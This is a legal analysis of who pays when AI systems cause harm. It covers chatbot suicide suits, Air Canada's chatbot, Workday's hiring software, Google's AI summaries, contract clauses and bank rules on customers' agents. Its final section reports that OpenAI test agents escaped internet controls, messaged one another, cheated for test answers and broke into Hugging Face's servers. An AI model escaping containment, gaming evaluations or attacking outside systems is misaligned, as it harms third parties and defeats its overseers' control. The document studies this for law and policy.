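Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in dissent that the duty to warn should fall on the maker of the dangerous part because it knows that part best. He asked whether, under the majority's reasoning, a seller of hot dog buns would have to warn about processed meat. The first condition excludes some such examples, though lawyers could still dispute what a product requires. The Court expressly limited its decision to maritime law, so a court hearing an AI case could adopt its reasoning but would not have to.

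### Selling access and helping to build

Suppose the developer of the model behind the pharmacy's chatbot only sells access to the model on standard terms. The application builder writes the instructions, connects the drug leaflets and decides not to ask customers about other medicines. The developer did not take part in that work, so under section 5 it would be liable only if the model itself were defective.

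That would be difficult to show for a general model. One wrong answer about warfarin hardly proves a defect in a product that thousands of firms use for different purposes, especially if the developer told them to test it before using it for medical advice. The patient would have a better case if the model often approved dangerous drug combinations, the developer knew this from its own tests, and a practical fix was available. Conway also did not have to decide whether model access sold over a network is a product at all.

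*DeVries* would add little to this developer's duties, because the model does not require a database of drug leaflets to work. The decision better fits software sold without a model, such as an agent platform that does nothing until the customer connects one. The platform's maker may know that any available model sometimes invents facts and that patients using the finished product will not expect this, in which case all three conditions might be met. But patients are unlikely to see the platform maker's name, so warning the application builder, which can add a safeguard, would probably do more good than warning patients.

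The developer's position changes if it sends engineers to help build the chatbot. Suppose the engineers advise keeping answers under sixty words and not asking about other medicines, because the extra question annoys customers. The developer has now substantially participated in integrating its model, and the integration has arguably made the product defective. Under section 5, the developer could be liable even if nothing is wrong with the model.

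This seems fair, because the developer influenced the decision that caused the harm. But because of the rule, a developer's lawyers might tell its engineers to stay away from customers' products, even though those engineers may be best able to spot a danger. The rule reduces this problem somewhat by requiring that the integration itself cause the defect. Engineers who persuade the builder to add a check for other medicines have not caused the chatbot to miss those medicines. Even so, the developer might have to go through an expensive lawsuit to prove what its engineers advised.

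### When one company makes both the model and the app

OpenAI trains its own models and offers them to the public through ChatGPT, so in the suits over ChatGPT the model supplier and the application maker are the same company. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, claim that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI denies that its product was responsible, according to Nolan. Florida's attorney general filed a different kind of suit on 1 June 2026.

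| | Garcia | Raine | Florida's suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the model | Character, allegedly using Google's technology | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who made the app | Character | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who sued | A user's mother | A user's parents | The state |
| Main claims | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence | Defective design, failure to warn | Deceptive practices, public nuisance |

OpenAI both supplies the model and makes the app, which helps the plaintiffs because they do not have to show whether the model's training or the app's memory feature caused the harm. But OpenAI is several legal entities. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five of them, along with the chief executive, Sam Altman, and gives each a different role. One governs the group and sets safety policy, another builds and markets the products, and another owns the technology. The state claims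 that all of them jointly design, operate and distribute ChatGPT, presumably so that none can blame the others.

Florida's consumer protection claim also makes it less important which part of a product failed. The state mainly argues that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy when it was not. It cites posts encouraging people to use ChatGPT to manage their healthcare, and says the posts did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. In a longer chain, this kind of claim would mostly affect whichever firm made promises to the public. If the pharmacy advertised its chatbot as reliable, it could be liable for that promise even if the error came from a model it could not inspect.

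Both suits are still at an early stage. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge put *Raine* and eleven other suits into one coordinated proceeding, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused them until a new judge was assigned to the group (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more suits on 14 October and expected them to join the proceeding. A federal wrongful-death suit over a man who killed his mother and himself is continuing separately, after a judge refused in April to pause it (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

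Florida's suit against OpenAI spent the summer in federal court before a judge returned it to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Eight more states sued on 14 October with broadly similar claims, including that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice.

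### Blaming the user

OpenAI had no separate supplier or application builder to blame. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's complaint, it argued instead that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. It also cited its terms, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent.

Misuse is a defence in American product law, but it is much weaker when the maker could have foreseen the misuse. Car makers, for example, have to design for crashes even though crashing is not a car's intended use. Chambers lists foreseeable misuse among the design questions that courts already consider. According to JURIST, OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide with it each week. OpenAI knows that it needs a safe way to respond to these conversations, even if it does not know which users are in danger.

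A particular person's actions are much harder to foresee. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This is close to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view of misuse by bad actors. The strength of OpenAI's argument will depend on what the gunman typed, because OpenAI would have difficulty claiming ignorance if he asked detailed questions about carrying out an attack, but not if he asked only ordinary questions about guns.

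The defence is also weaker when the user is a child. Until August 2024 Character.AI was rated for ages 12 and over, so a 14-year-old who chatted with its characters was using the app as its maker expected. Terms that require a parent's consent do little to prevent misuse if nobody checks for it.

A developer that only sells access to its model has a better argument, because it may have no way to learn a user's age. The application builder can ask users their age and decide which topics the chatbot will discuss. Neither the builder nor the pharmacy could plausibly claim that the warfarin patient misused the chatbot, because it was there to answer questions about medicines. That would be true even if the pharmacy pointed to a notice advising customers to check with a pharmacist.

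## Businesses that use AI on customers and applicants: Air Canada, Workday and Google

The chatbot app in *Garcia* was its maker's main product, but most businesses that use AI sell something else. An airline puts a chatbot on its website to answer routine questions, and an employer buys software to sort job applications. If the system gives wrong advice or treats someone unfairly, the business may blame the software, and the software company may reply that the business chose to use it. A Canadian tribunal, a US court and a German court have each considered a version of this argument.

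### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers lower fares to bereaved passengers. Its chatbot told Moffatt that people who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which doesn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the lower fare within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

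Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was wrong, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

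Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "remarkable". People often attribute the first phrase to Air Canada, but it is the tribunal's summary. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for what it told people. The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, since businesses are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work.

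The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was one click away. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, or to check one against the other.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Two small addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt $20, because the fares and taxes the tribunal lists give damages of $670.88.

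*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. One tribunal member decided the small claim on written evidence, and the decision doesn't bind courts. The tribunal also did not decide whether a well-written clause would have protected Air Canada, because the airline relied on terms in its contract with passengers but never produced them.

Still, Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot or trained any model behind it. The patient who took ibuprofen with warfarin could likewise start with the pharmacy, and a link to the correct drug leaflet would probably not excuse the chatbot's answer. The patient would have more trouble than Moffatt proving the harm, because a court can calculate an overpaid fare from receipts but would need medical evidence about what caused the bleeding.

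### Workday as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. He got none of them, and says the rejections often came within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

Workday was not going to employ Mobley, but US employment discrimination laws, which mainly cover employers, also cover "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in Northern California, allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' agent because they had handed it part of their hiring. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his claims of disparate impact proceed. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

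Lin distinguished Workday's alleged role from a spreadsheet maker's. An employer could use a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and reject everyone over forty, but the spreadsheet's maker would have no part in that decision. According to the complaint, Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others.

It isn't always clear which side of this line a product falls on. Lin's May 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* describes a tool that compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A recruiter could treat the grade as one piece of information or never look at anyone graded "low". *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) proposes that the vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never override its recommendations. That is a sensible test of who decides, but it makes the vendor's liability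 depend on how thousands of recruiters behave, which the vendor may not know.

Agency law raises another difficulty. An agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for (the principal), but employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run. Chang answers that a principal needs only the right to control its agent, even if it never uses that right. Employers can switch features off, change their settings, check the results, override them or cancel the contract. This argument is convincing for the decision to use the tool, but less so for the way the tool ranks people, which is what Mobley complains about.

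California's October 2025 regulations have since removed some of the doubt for claims under California law by defining an agent as anyone who performs a function that employers traditionally perform, including through an automated system. Chang would not extend the theory to a developer that publishes a model's weights for an employer to download and run, because the employer has delegated nothing to that developer.

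The case could be very large, because Workday disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let people over forty join the age claim as a group, known as a collective. More than 15,000 have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

Workday has tried several times to narrow the case. It argued that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law. An earlier ruling had allowed such claims, but Workday said that ruling relied on deference to the employment regulator's opinion, a practice the Supreme Court told judges to stop in 2024. Lin disagreed that the ruling depended on such deference. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that by early July 2026 she had also largely rejected Workday's attempt to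 dismiss newer claims. The law firm Duane Morris describes that decision as mainly procedural.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to refuse permission for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three features at issue and that each customer decides whether to turn them on. Workday also argues there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

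Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features did no harm, since most job applications end in rejection or silence. But it means the plaintiffs can't prove their case just by listing rejections.

Lin has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates, or made a final ruling on whether Workday is an agent. If she breaks up the collective, applicants could still use the agency theory, but each might have to sue alone, which few could afford. The theory also does not help the pharmacy's patient, because it depends on the wording of discrimination laws.

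### Google's summaries

In January 2026 someone searched Google for a German publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google showed an AI Overview, a summary written by its AI, above the usual links. The summary began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge. It had apparently mixed the publisher up with other companies. The first source it cited did not mention the publisher.

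The publisher and one of its subsidiaries asked a court to stop Google from repeating the claims. Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled largely in their favour on 28 May, in a decision that the press reported in June. It treated the summaries as Google's own statements. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives a detailed account of how it dealt with Google's defences:

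| Google's defence | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| It only displayed other people's information, as a search engine does | The summary had its own wording and structure, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained |
| It had to act only after being told of an obvious violation | It could have checked the summary against its sources, and did not do so even after the publishers complained |
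| Users know that AI makes mistakes and can follow the links | The summary made sense on its own and carried no warning, and a speaker is still liable for a false statement that readers could check |
| Customers had posted bad reviews of the publisher | The reviews were about poor service, not hidden subscriptions |
| The summary no longer appeared | It could come back, and Google had not given a binding promise to prevent that |

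For years German courts had protected search engines from most liability for the pages they link to, partly because nobody could use the internet without search engines. The Munich court thought people could manage without AI summaries. It also worried that the publishers would have nobody to sue if Google were not liable, since the linked pages did not contain the false claims.

The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It did not award damages, and the publishers lost on two of their claims. Nieuws.nl's *Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google said it would appeal. A spokesperson said the ruling was "not yet final", according to Security Management.

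Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court reached a different result on different facts. A perfume brand complained that AI Overviews had mentioned its trademarks while pointing users to cheaper imitations. The court held that Google had not used the trademarks in its own advertising, because the summaries closely followed the search results and linked each statement to a source. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) reconciles the rulings by distinguishing summaries that still look like a set of search results from those that have become statements by the provider. If that is right, an AI search company can reduce its risk by keeping its summaries close to their sources.

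The argument that users can check for themselves is stronger if the user did check. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over false information that ChatGPT gave a journalist. The journalist realised within about an hour and a half that it was false. Most people who ask a pharmacy's chatbot about a sore knee will not check the answer that way.

Google built and runs its own AI, and the Munich court relied partly on the fact that only Google could influence how the system worked. A pharmacy that rents a model has no such influence, but its chatbot also answers in its own words on the pharmacy's website, and customers would reasonably take the answer as the pharmacy's.

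### Should the deployer answer for the AI?

Schneier (2026) generalizes from the Air Canada and Google cases in *AI and Liability*, arguing that an AI agent is an agent of whoever deploys it and that the law should treat it as one. A company is bound by contracts its human agents sign on its behalf, and it would be liable for mistakes in summaries it paid people to write. If using AI removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace careful people with error-prone machines, which would cost less and shield them from lawsuits.

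Schneier uses "agent" to mean the software, with the company using it as the principal, whereas the alleged agent in *Mobley* is Workday, the vendor. Software has no money and can't be sued, so Schneier's rule in practice makes the deployer liable. The theory in *Mobley* would let people sue the vendor as well.

Schneier also calculates that Google's summaries contain about 16,000 errors a second, based on an error rate of 10% and five trillion searches a year. The calculation assumes every search produces a summary, so the true figure is presumably lower. He is right that even a small share of harmful errors would affect many people at that scale.

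One objection is that deployers can't inspect the AI systems they buy, so making the pharmacy liable for every mistake could punish it for problems it could neither see nor fix.

But employers can't see inside their employees' heads either, and they are still liable for what those employees do at work. The pharmacy can still test the chatbot and refuse to launch it if it fails. It also chose to use a chatbot where it might have used a pharmacist, and it gets the savings. These are good reasons to let the patient claim from the pharmacy first.

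They are weaker when no single deployer could have found the problem. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 50% of younger applicants and 45% of equally qualified older ones. An employer with 100 applicants in each group would see, on average, a gap of five percentage points, but chance alone often produces gaps of seven points or more in groups that small. With 10,000 applicants in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of even two points, so the bias would be easy to detect. A vendor that serves thousands of employers can make that comparison if it has the data. Workday says the data it handed over in the lawsuit does not include applicants' ages, so it might have to start collecting or estimating them.

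So the vendor should be responsible for faults that only it can repair and for faults that show up only across many customers. The deployer can still be responsible too, because the injured person can have a claim against both.

### How contracts move the loss

After the injured person has been paid, the firms may still argue over who bears the cost. Their contracts usually settle this, mainly through three kinds of clause. A liability cap limits how much one firm can recover from the other. An exclusion rules out some kinds of claim. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other firm's losses, such as the cost of a lawsuit by an outsider.

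Docker, which sells tools for building and running software, uses two of these for AI agents. PromptArmor's blog post *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* quotes terms in which Docker excludes liability for anything an AI agent does, produces or fails to do, foreseeable or not. The customer must also defend Docker against outsiders' claims over the agent's actions and cover Docker's losses. PromptArmor picked these terms as examples of deflecting liability, so they may be harsher than most. But excluding liability for foreseeable actions is hard to justify, because a vendor that can foresee a danger is often the firm best able to prevent it.

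Chang is less worried about contracts. Workday already negotiates indemnities with its customers, and Chang expects the law to first hold the real decision-maker liable and the firms to then negotiate who pays. That may work for a large employer with its own lawyers, but a small pharmacy chain will more likely be offered standard terms.

Suppose the warfarin patient wins $400,000 from the pharmacy, and everyone agrees that the application builder's poor testing caused the harm. The pharmacy pays the builder $5,000 a month, and their contract caps the builder's liability at a year's fees, as software contracts commonly do. The builder paid the model developer $9,000 that year under a contract with the same kind of cap, and has a valid claim against the developer because the model also contributed to the harm.

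| | Pays | Recovers from its supplier | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | $400,000 | $60,000 | $340,000 |
| Application builder | $60,000 | $9,000 | $51,000 |
| Model developer | $9,000 | Nothing | $9,000 |

The pharmacy ends up with 85% of the loss, although the other two firms made the mistakes. The cap depends on the price of the service, not on how much harm the service can do. Vendors have a fair argument for it, since a firm that earns $60,000 a year from a customer couldn't stay in business if each customer might cost it millions. Insurance is one answer, and another is to negotiate a higher cap for injuries to patients than for ordinary problems such as downtime.

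Contracts can also require human review. The builder's terms might require a pharmacist to approve every answer about drug interactions before the customer sees it, which would probably have caught the ibuprofen mistake. But a chatbot meant to answer immediately, even at midnight, can't wait for approval, so the pharmacy might break the condition on the first day. The builder could then refuse to pay even the $60,000. A review clause is useful only if the product gives someone the time and information to do the review.

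None of these clauses binds the patient, who never agreed to cap the builder's liability at $60,000. The patient could therefore sue the builder directly for negligence and claim the full $400,000.

The pharmacy could still end up paying if the builder's terms included an indemnity like Docker's. The builder would pay the patient and then demand the $400,000 from the pharmacy. The patient would be no worse off unless one of the firms ran out of money, but the builder would have less reason to test its next chatbot carefully.

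The pharmacy might try to protect itself with terms that customers accept before they start chatting. The patient would be a party to those terms, but the law often limits their effect. In England, for example, a business can't exclude liability for personal injury caused by its own negligence.

### JPMorgan and customers' own agents

A bank has a contract with its customers, so it can use the contract's terms to make them bear a loss. *You don't want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. The bank warned customers the same day that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports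 similar warnings from other large US banks.

Chase's terms, as PromptArmor quotes them, allow some agents if they identify themselves and label their traffic. But whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its "actions or errors", even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it". This goes further than ordinary agency law, under which a person is usually not bound by an agent who exceeds their instructions, unless they made it look as if the agent had permission. A separate indemnity in JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use* applies to anyone who accesses its customers' account data. Accessing the data counts as accepting the indemnity, which includes losses from a breach of their own systems or of any system they shared the data with.

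The bank has a reasonable case. It didn't choose the agent and can't test it, and a program that logs in with the customer's password may look like the customer. If the bank had to refund every mistake, its other customers would be paying for software they don't use.

US law normally limits what consumers lose when someone makes a payment without their permission. But CBA, a trade group for retail banks, warns that this protection may not apply to payments made by AI agents. It says consumers who hand over a card or password "may" be liable for what the recipient does with it, including payments the consumer did not intend. CBA's members benefit from this reading of the law.

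The customer is also poorly placed, because they can't inspect the agent and may not know that using it could remove a legal protection. The agent's maker is the one that can test it, limit its spending and make it ask before paying a new recipient. The EU's new product liability rules will make companies that sell defective agents under their own brand liable for injuries, whatever their contracts say, but according to ActuIA the rules don't cover lost money. A customer whose agent sends $5,000 to the wrong person would therefore have to claim under the maker's own terms, which might exclude liability, as Docker's do.

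## Harm during testing: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another firm in the AI stack, whose website hosts models and datasets for much of the industry. Unlike a bank customer who gives an AI agent a password, Hugging Face had not chosen to use the agents. The agents that did most of the damage ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so OpenAI had no application builder, deployer or user to blame.

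### From a hacking test to a real attack

The fullest public account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises a longer technical report. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI used weaker safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got around the controls, began leaving messages for one another, and looked for answers on other companies' systems.

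| Date in 2026 | Event, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | An agent in a training run gets onto the internet. One team at OpenAI notices forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity causes an outage in an internal system, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes its repairs. Agents get back onto the internet the same day |
| 9 July | An agent breaks into an application that a customer runs on Modal, a cloud platform |
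| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its servers |
| 13–19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own research systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's working servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 passwords and other secrets stored inside OpenAI. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its customers' data. California alleges that hundreds of agents took part and that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days.

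The agents were mostly trying to get test answers, which have little value to anyone else. The access they gained was more worrying than what they took, because an intruder with that much control over a site that distributes models might be able to tamper with a model that thousands of application builders then download.

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating but believed that the marking program would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

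Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, and that it notified Hugging Face after making the connection. California says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. In all three versions, Hugging Face was dealing with the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The alert OpenAI describes was about its own systems, so OpenAI might have taken even longer if the agents had left those systems alone.

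### What OpenAI knew beforehand

If Hugging Face sued for negligence, its best evidence would be what happened before 8 July. One team at OpenAI had seen agents on the internet in May, and another had spent several days repairing damage agents had caused. OpenAI then resumed its hacking tests. It says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents were communicating or what this implied. That may well be true, and it illustrates the problem of many hands inside one company. But courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs, so poor communication between teams would be a weak defence.

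A claimant normally has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. OpenAI could fairly say that it did not foresee this particular attack, since the agents used unreported flaws in Hugging Face's software, but an agent breaking into a computer during a test of its hacking ability seems to meet the standard, especially once agents have already escaped the test environment.

Hugging Face would still face difficulties because California courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they had lost after a gas leak drove residents from the area. Hugging Face has a better case than those businesses because the agents entered its own servers, which it then had to clean up.

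OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault because of its own weak points. If a court put the loss at $10 million and found Hugging Face 10% responsible, OpenAI would owe $9 million under California's rules on shared fault. Some of the login credentials the agents used were publicly exposed, but they belonged to Hugging Face's users, so it is not obvious that Hugging Face should be held responsible for them.

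### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main claims.

The first is unfair competition, which under California law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state can enforce this law without showing that anyone bought a defective product. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments, while it broke its internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

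The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a large part of the community, traditionally including pollution. California courts have also applied it to companies that promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and ordered them to pay for dealing with the paint. Knowledge is also central to Bonta's claim. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew, or should have known, was flawed.

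Bonta alleges that the attack was one of many. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without details of each case, since an agent that opens a forbidden web page and one that breaks into a company might both count. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding those details. The cases would help the state most if many came before July, because they would then have been warnings. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

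The state's most interesting argument is Bonta's claim that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is partly too simple, because anyone who runs a server already has to defend it against criminals, and the same defences work against a stray AI agent. But OpenAI chose to run the test, benefits from the results, and could have improved one test environment. The alternative is for every organisation on the internet to prepare for an attack by hundreds of agents working around the clock. Hugging Face probably could not have bought protection against flaws that nobody knew about.

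California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also seeks civil penalties. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover its losses from the attack.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. OpenAI also says it delayed some training, locked away the model most responsible and is further restricting internet access.

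Pusateri is right that other developers have the problem too. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models broke into real systems during testing. Johnson notes that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

A common failing can still be negligent, though. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a US case from 1932, a court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court said a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Pusateri's point is a better argument for rules that apply to every developer than for excusing this one.

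The new safeguards may matter more in court, where a judge might see less need for an order if OpenAI can show that its tests are now secure. The penalties for past conduct would remain. OpenAI's openness also counts in its favour, since much of the public evidence against it, including evidence of the events of May, comes from its own report.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover a test?

The European Commission is considering whether the Hugging Face attack broke the AI Act. It is also looking at Anthropic, whose Claude model got into three outside organisations during testing. Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but its AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October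 that its requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

The companies may have had no duty under the Act to prevent these accidents, because it does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into use. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exempts the tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that means deliberately trying a system outside a laboratory. OpenAI meant to keep its agents in a simulated environment, so this exception fits these tests poorly, even though the agents ended up on real servers.

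The Commission has an argument based on the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from a model's development. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, a company that sells advanced models in the EU must also account for the risks of developing its next one.

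The lawyers' reading follows the exemption's wording more closely, at least for a model that never went on the market. But the Act requires providers of advanced models to test them against attack, and OpenAI says it runs hacking tests partly to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Under the lawyers' reading, a provider could oddly be fined for failing to test a model, but not for testing it so carelessly that the model attacked another company.

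The exemption would also be harder to claim for a model already on the market. Agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If that model was on the EU market by then, its provider's duties had already begun.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or January. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, but Hugging Face would not receive the money. Whether the EU needs a new law on compensation for AI harms is a separate debate.

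### Who would pay under American proposals

Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI has described the attack as involving "dangerous actions that no human directed". That may be accurate, but it would not be a defence if Hugging Face sued in California.

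AB 316 does not by itself make anyone liable. A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly to blame. In a longer chain, the law would stop the pharmacy, its fine-tuner and the model developer from blaming the chatbot, but they could still blame one another.

Criminal law has a larger gap, because the main US law against hacking applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue agents on 30 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for making technology companies liable for their agents' attacks. He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026,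 *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

In the Hugging Face attack, one company was both the developer and the operator. Once an agent was on sale, these would often be different firms. If a hospital's scheduling agent broke into a supplier's computers, the hospital would be an obvious candidate for "operator", although it might have had no way to see the danger. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect companies using powerful agents to face substantial penalties too, leading to another round of lawsuits as the companies fight back.

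Other proposals would place the cost on developers:

| Proposal | Who would answer for the harm | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act | Developers, whom outsiders could sue more easily | Announced in October 2026 |
| A federal "duty of care" | Developers, who would have to prove to the commerce secretary that they take reasonable precautions | Under discussion among senators in September 2026 |
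| Liability for ultrahazardous activities | Developers, even if they were careful | Proposed by Porcaro in July 2026 |

Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's plan would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Hugging Face is such a third party. Under the duty of care, by contrast, an official could ask for proof of precautions before anything went wrong, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would have been useful in May, when OpenAI had the first signs of trouble and no outsider had yet suffered a loss.

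American courts have long imposed strict liability on a few uncommon activities, such as blasting with explosives, that remain very dangerous even with reasonable care. Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because nobody can completely remove its risk to computer systems.

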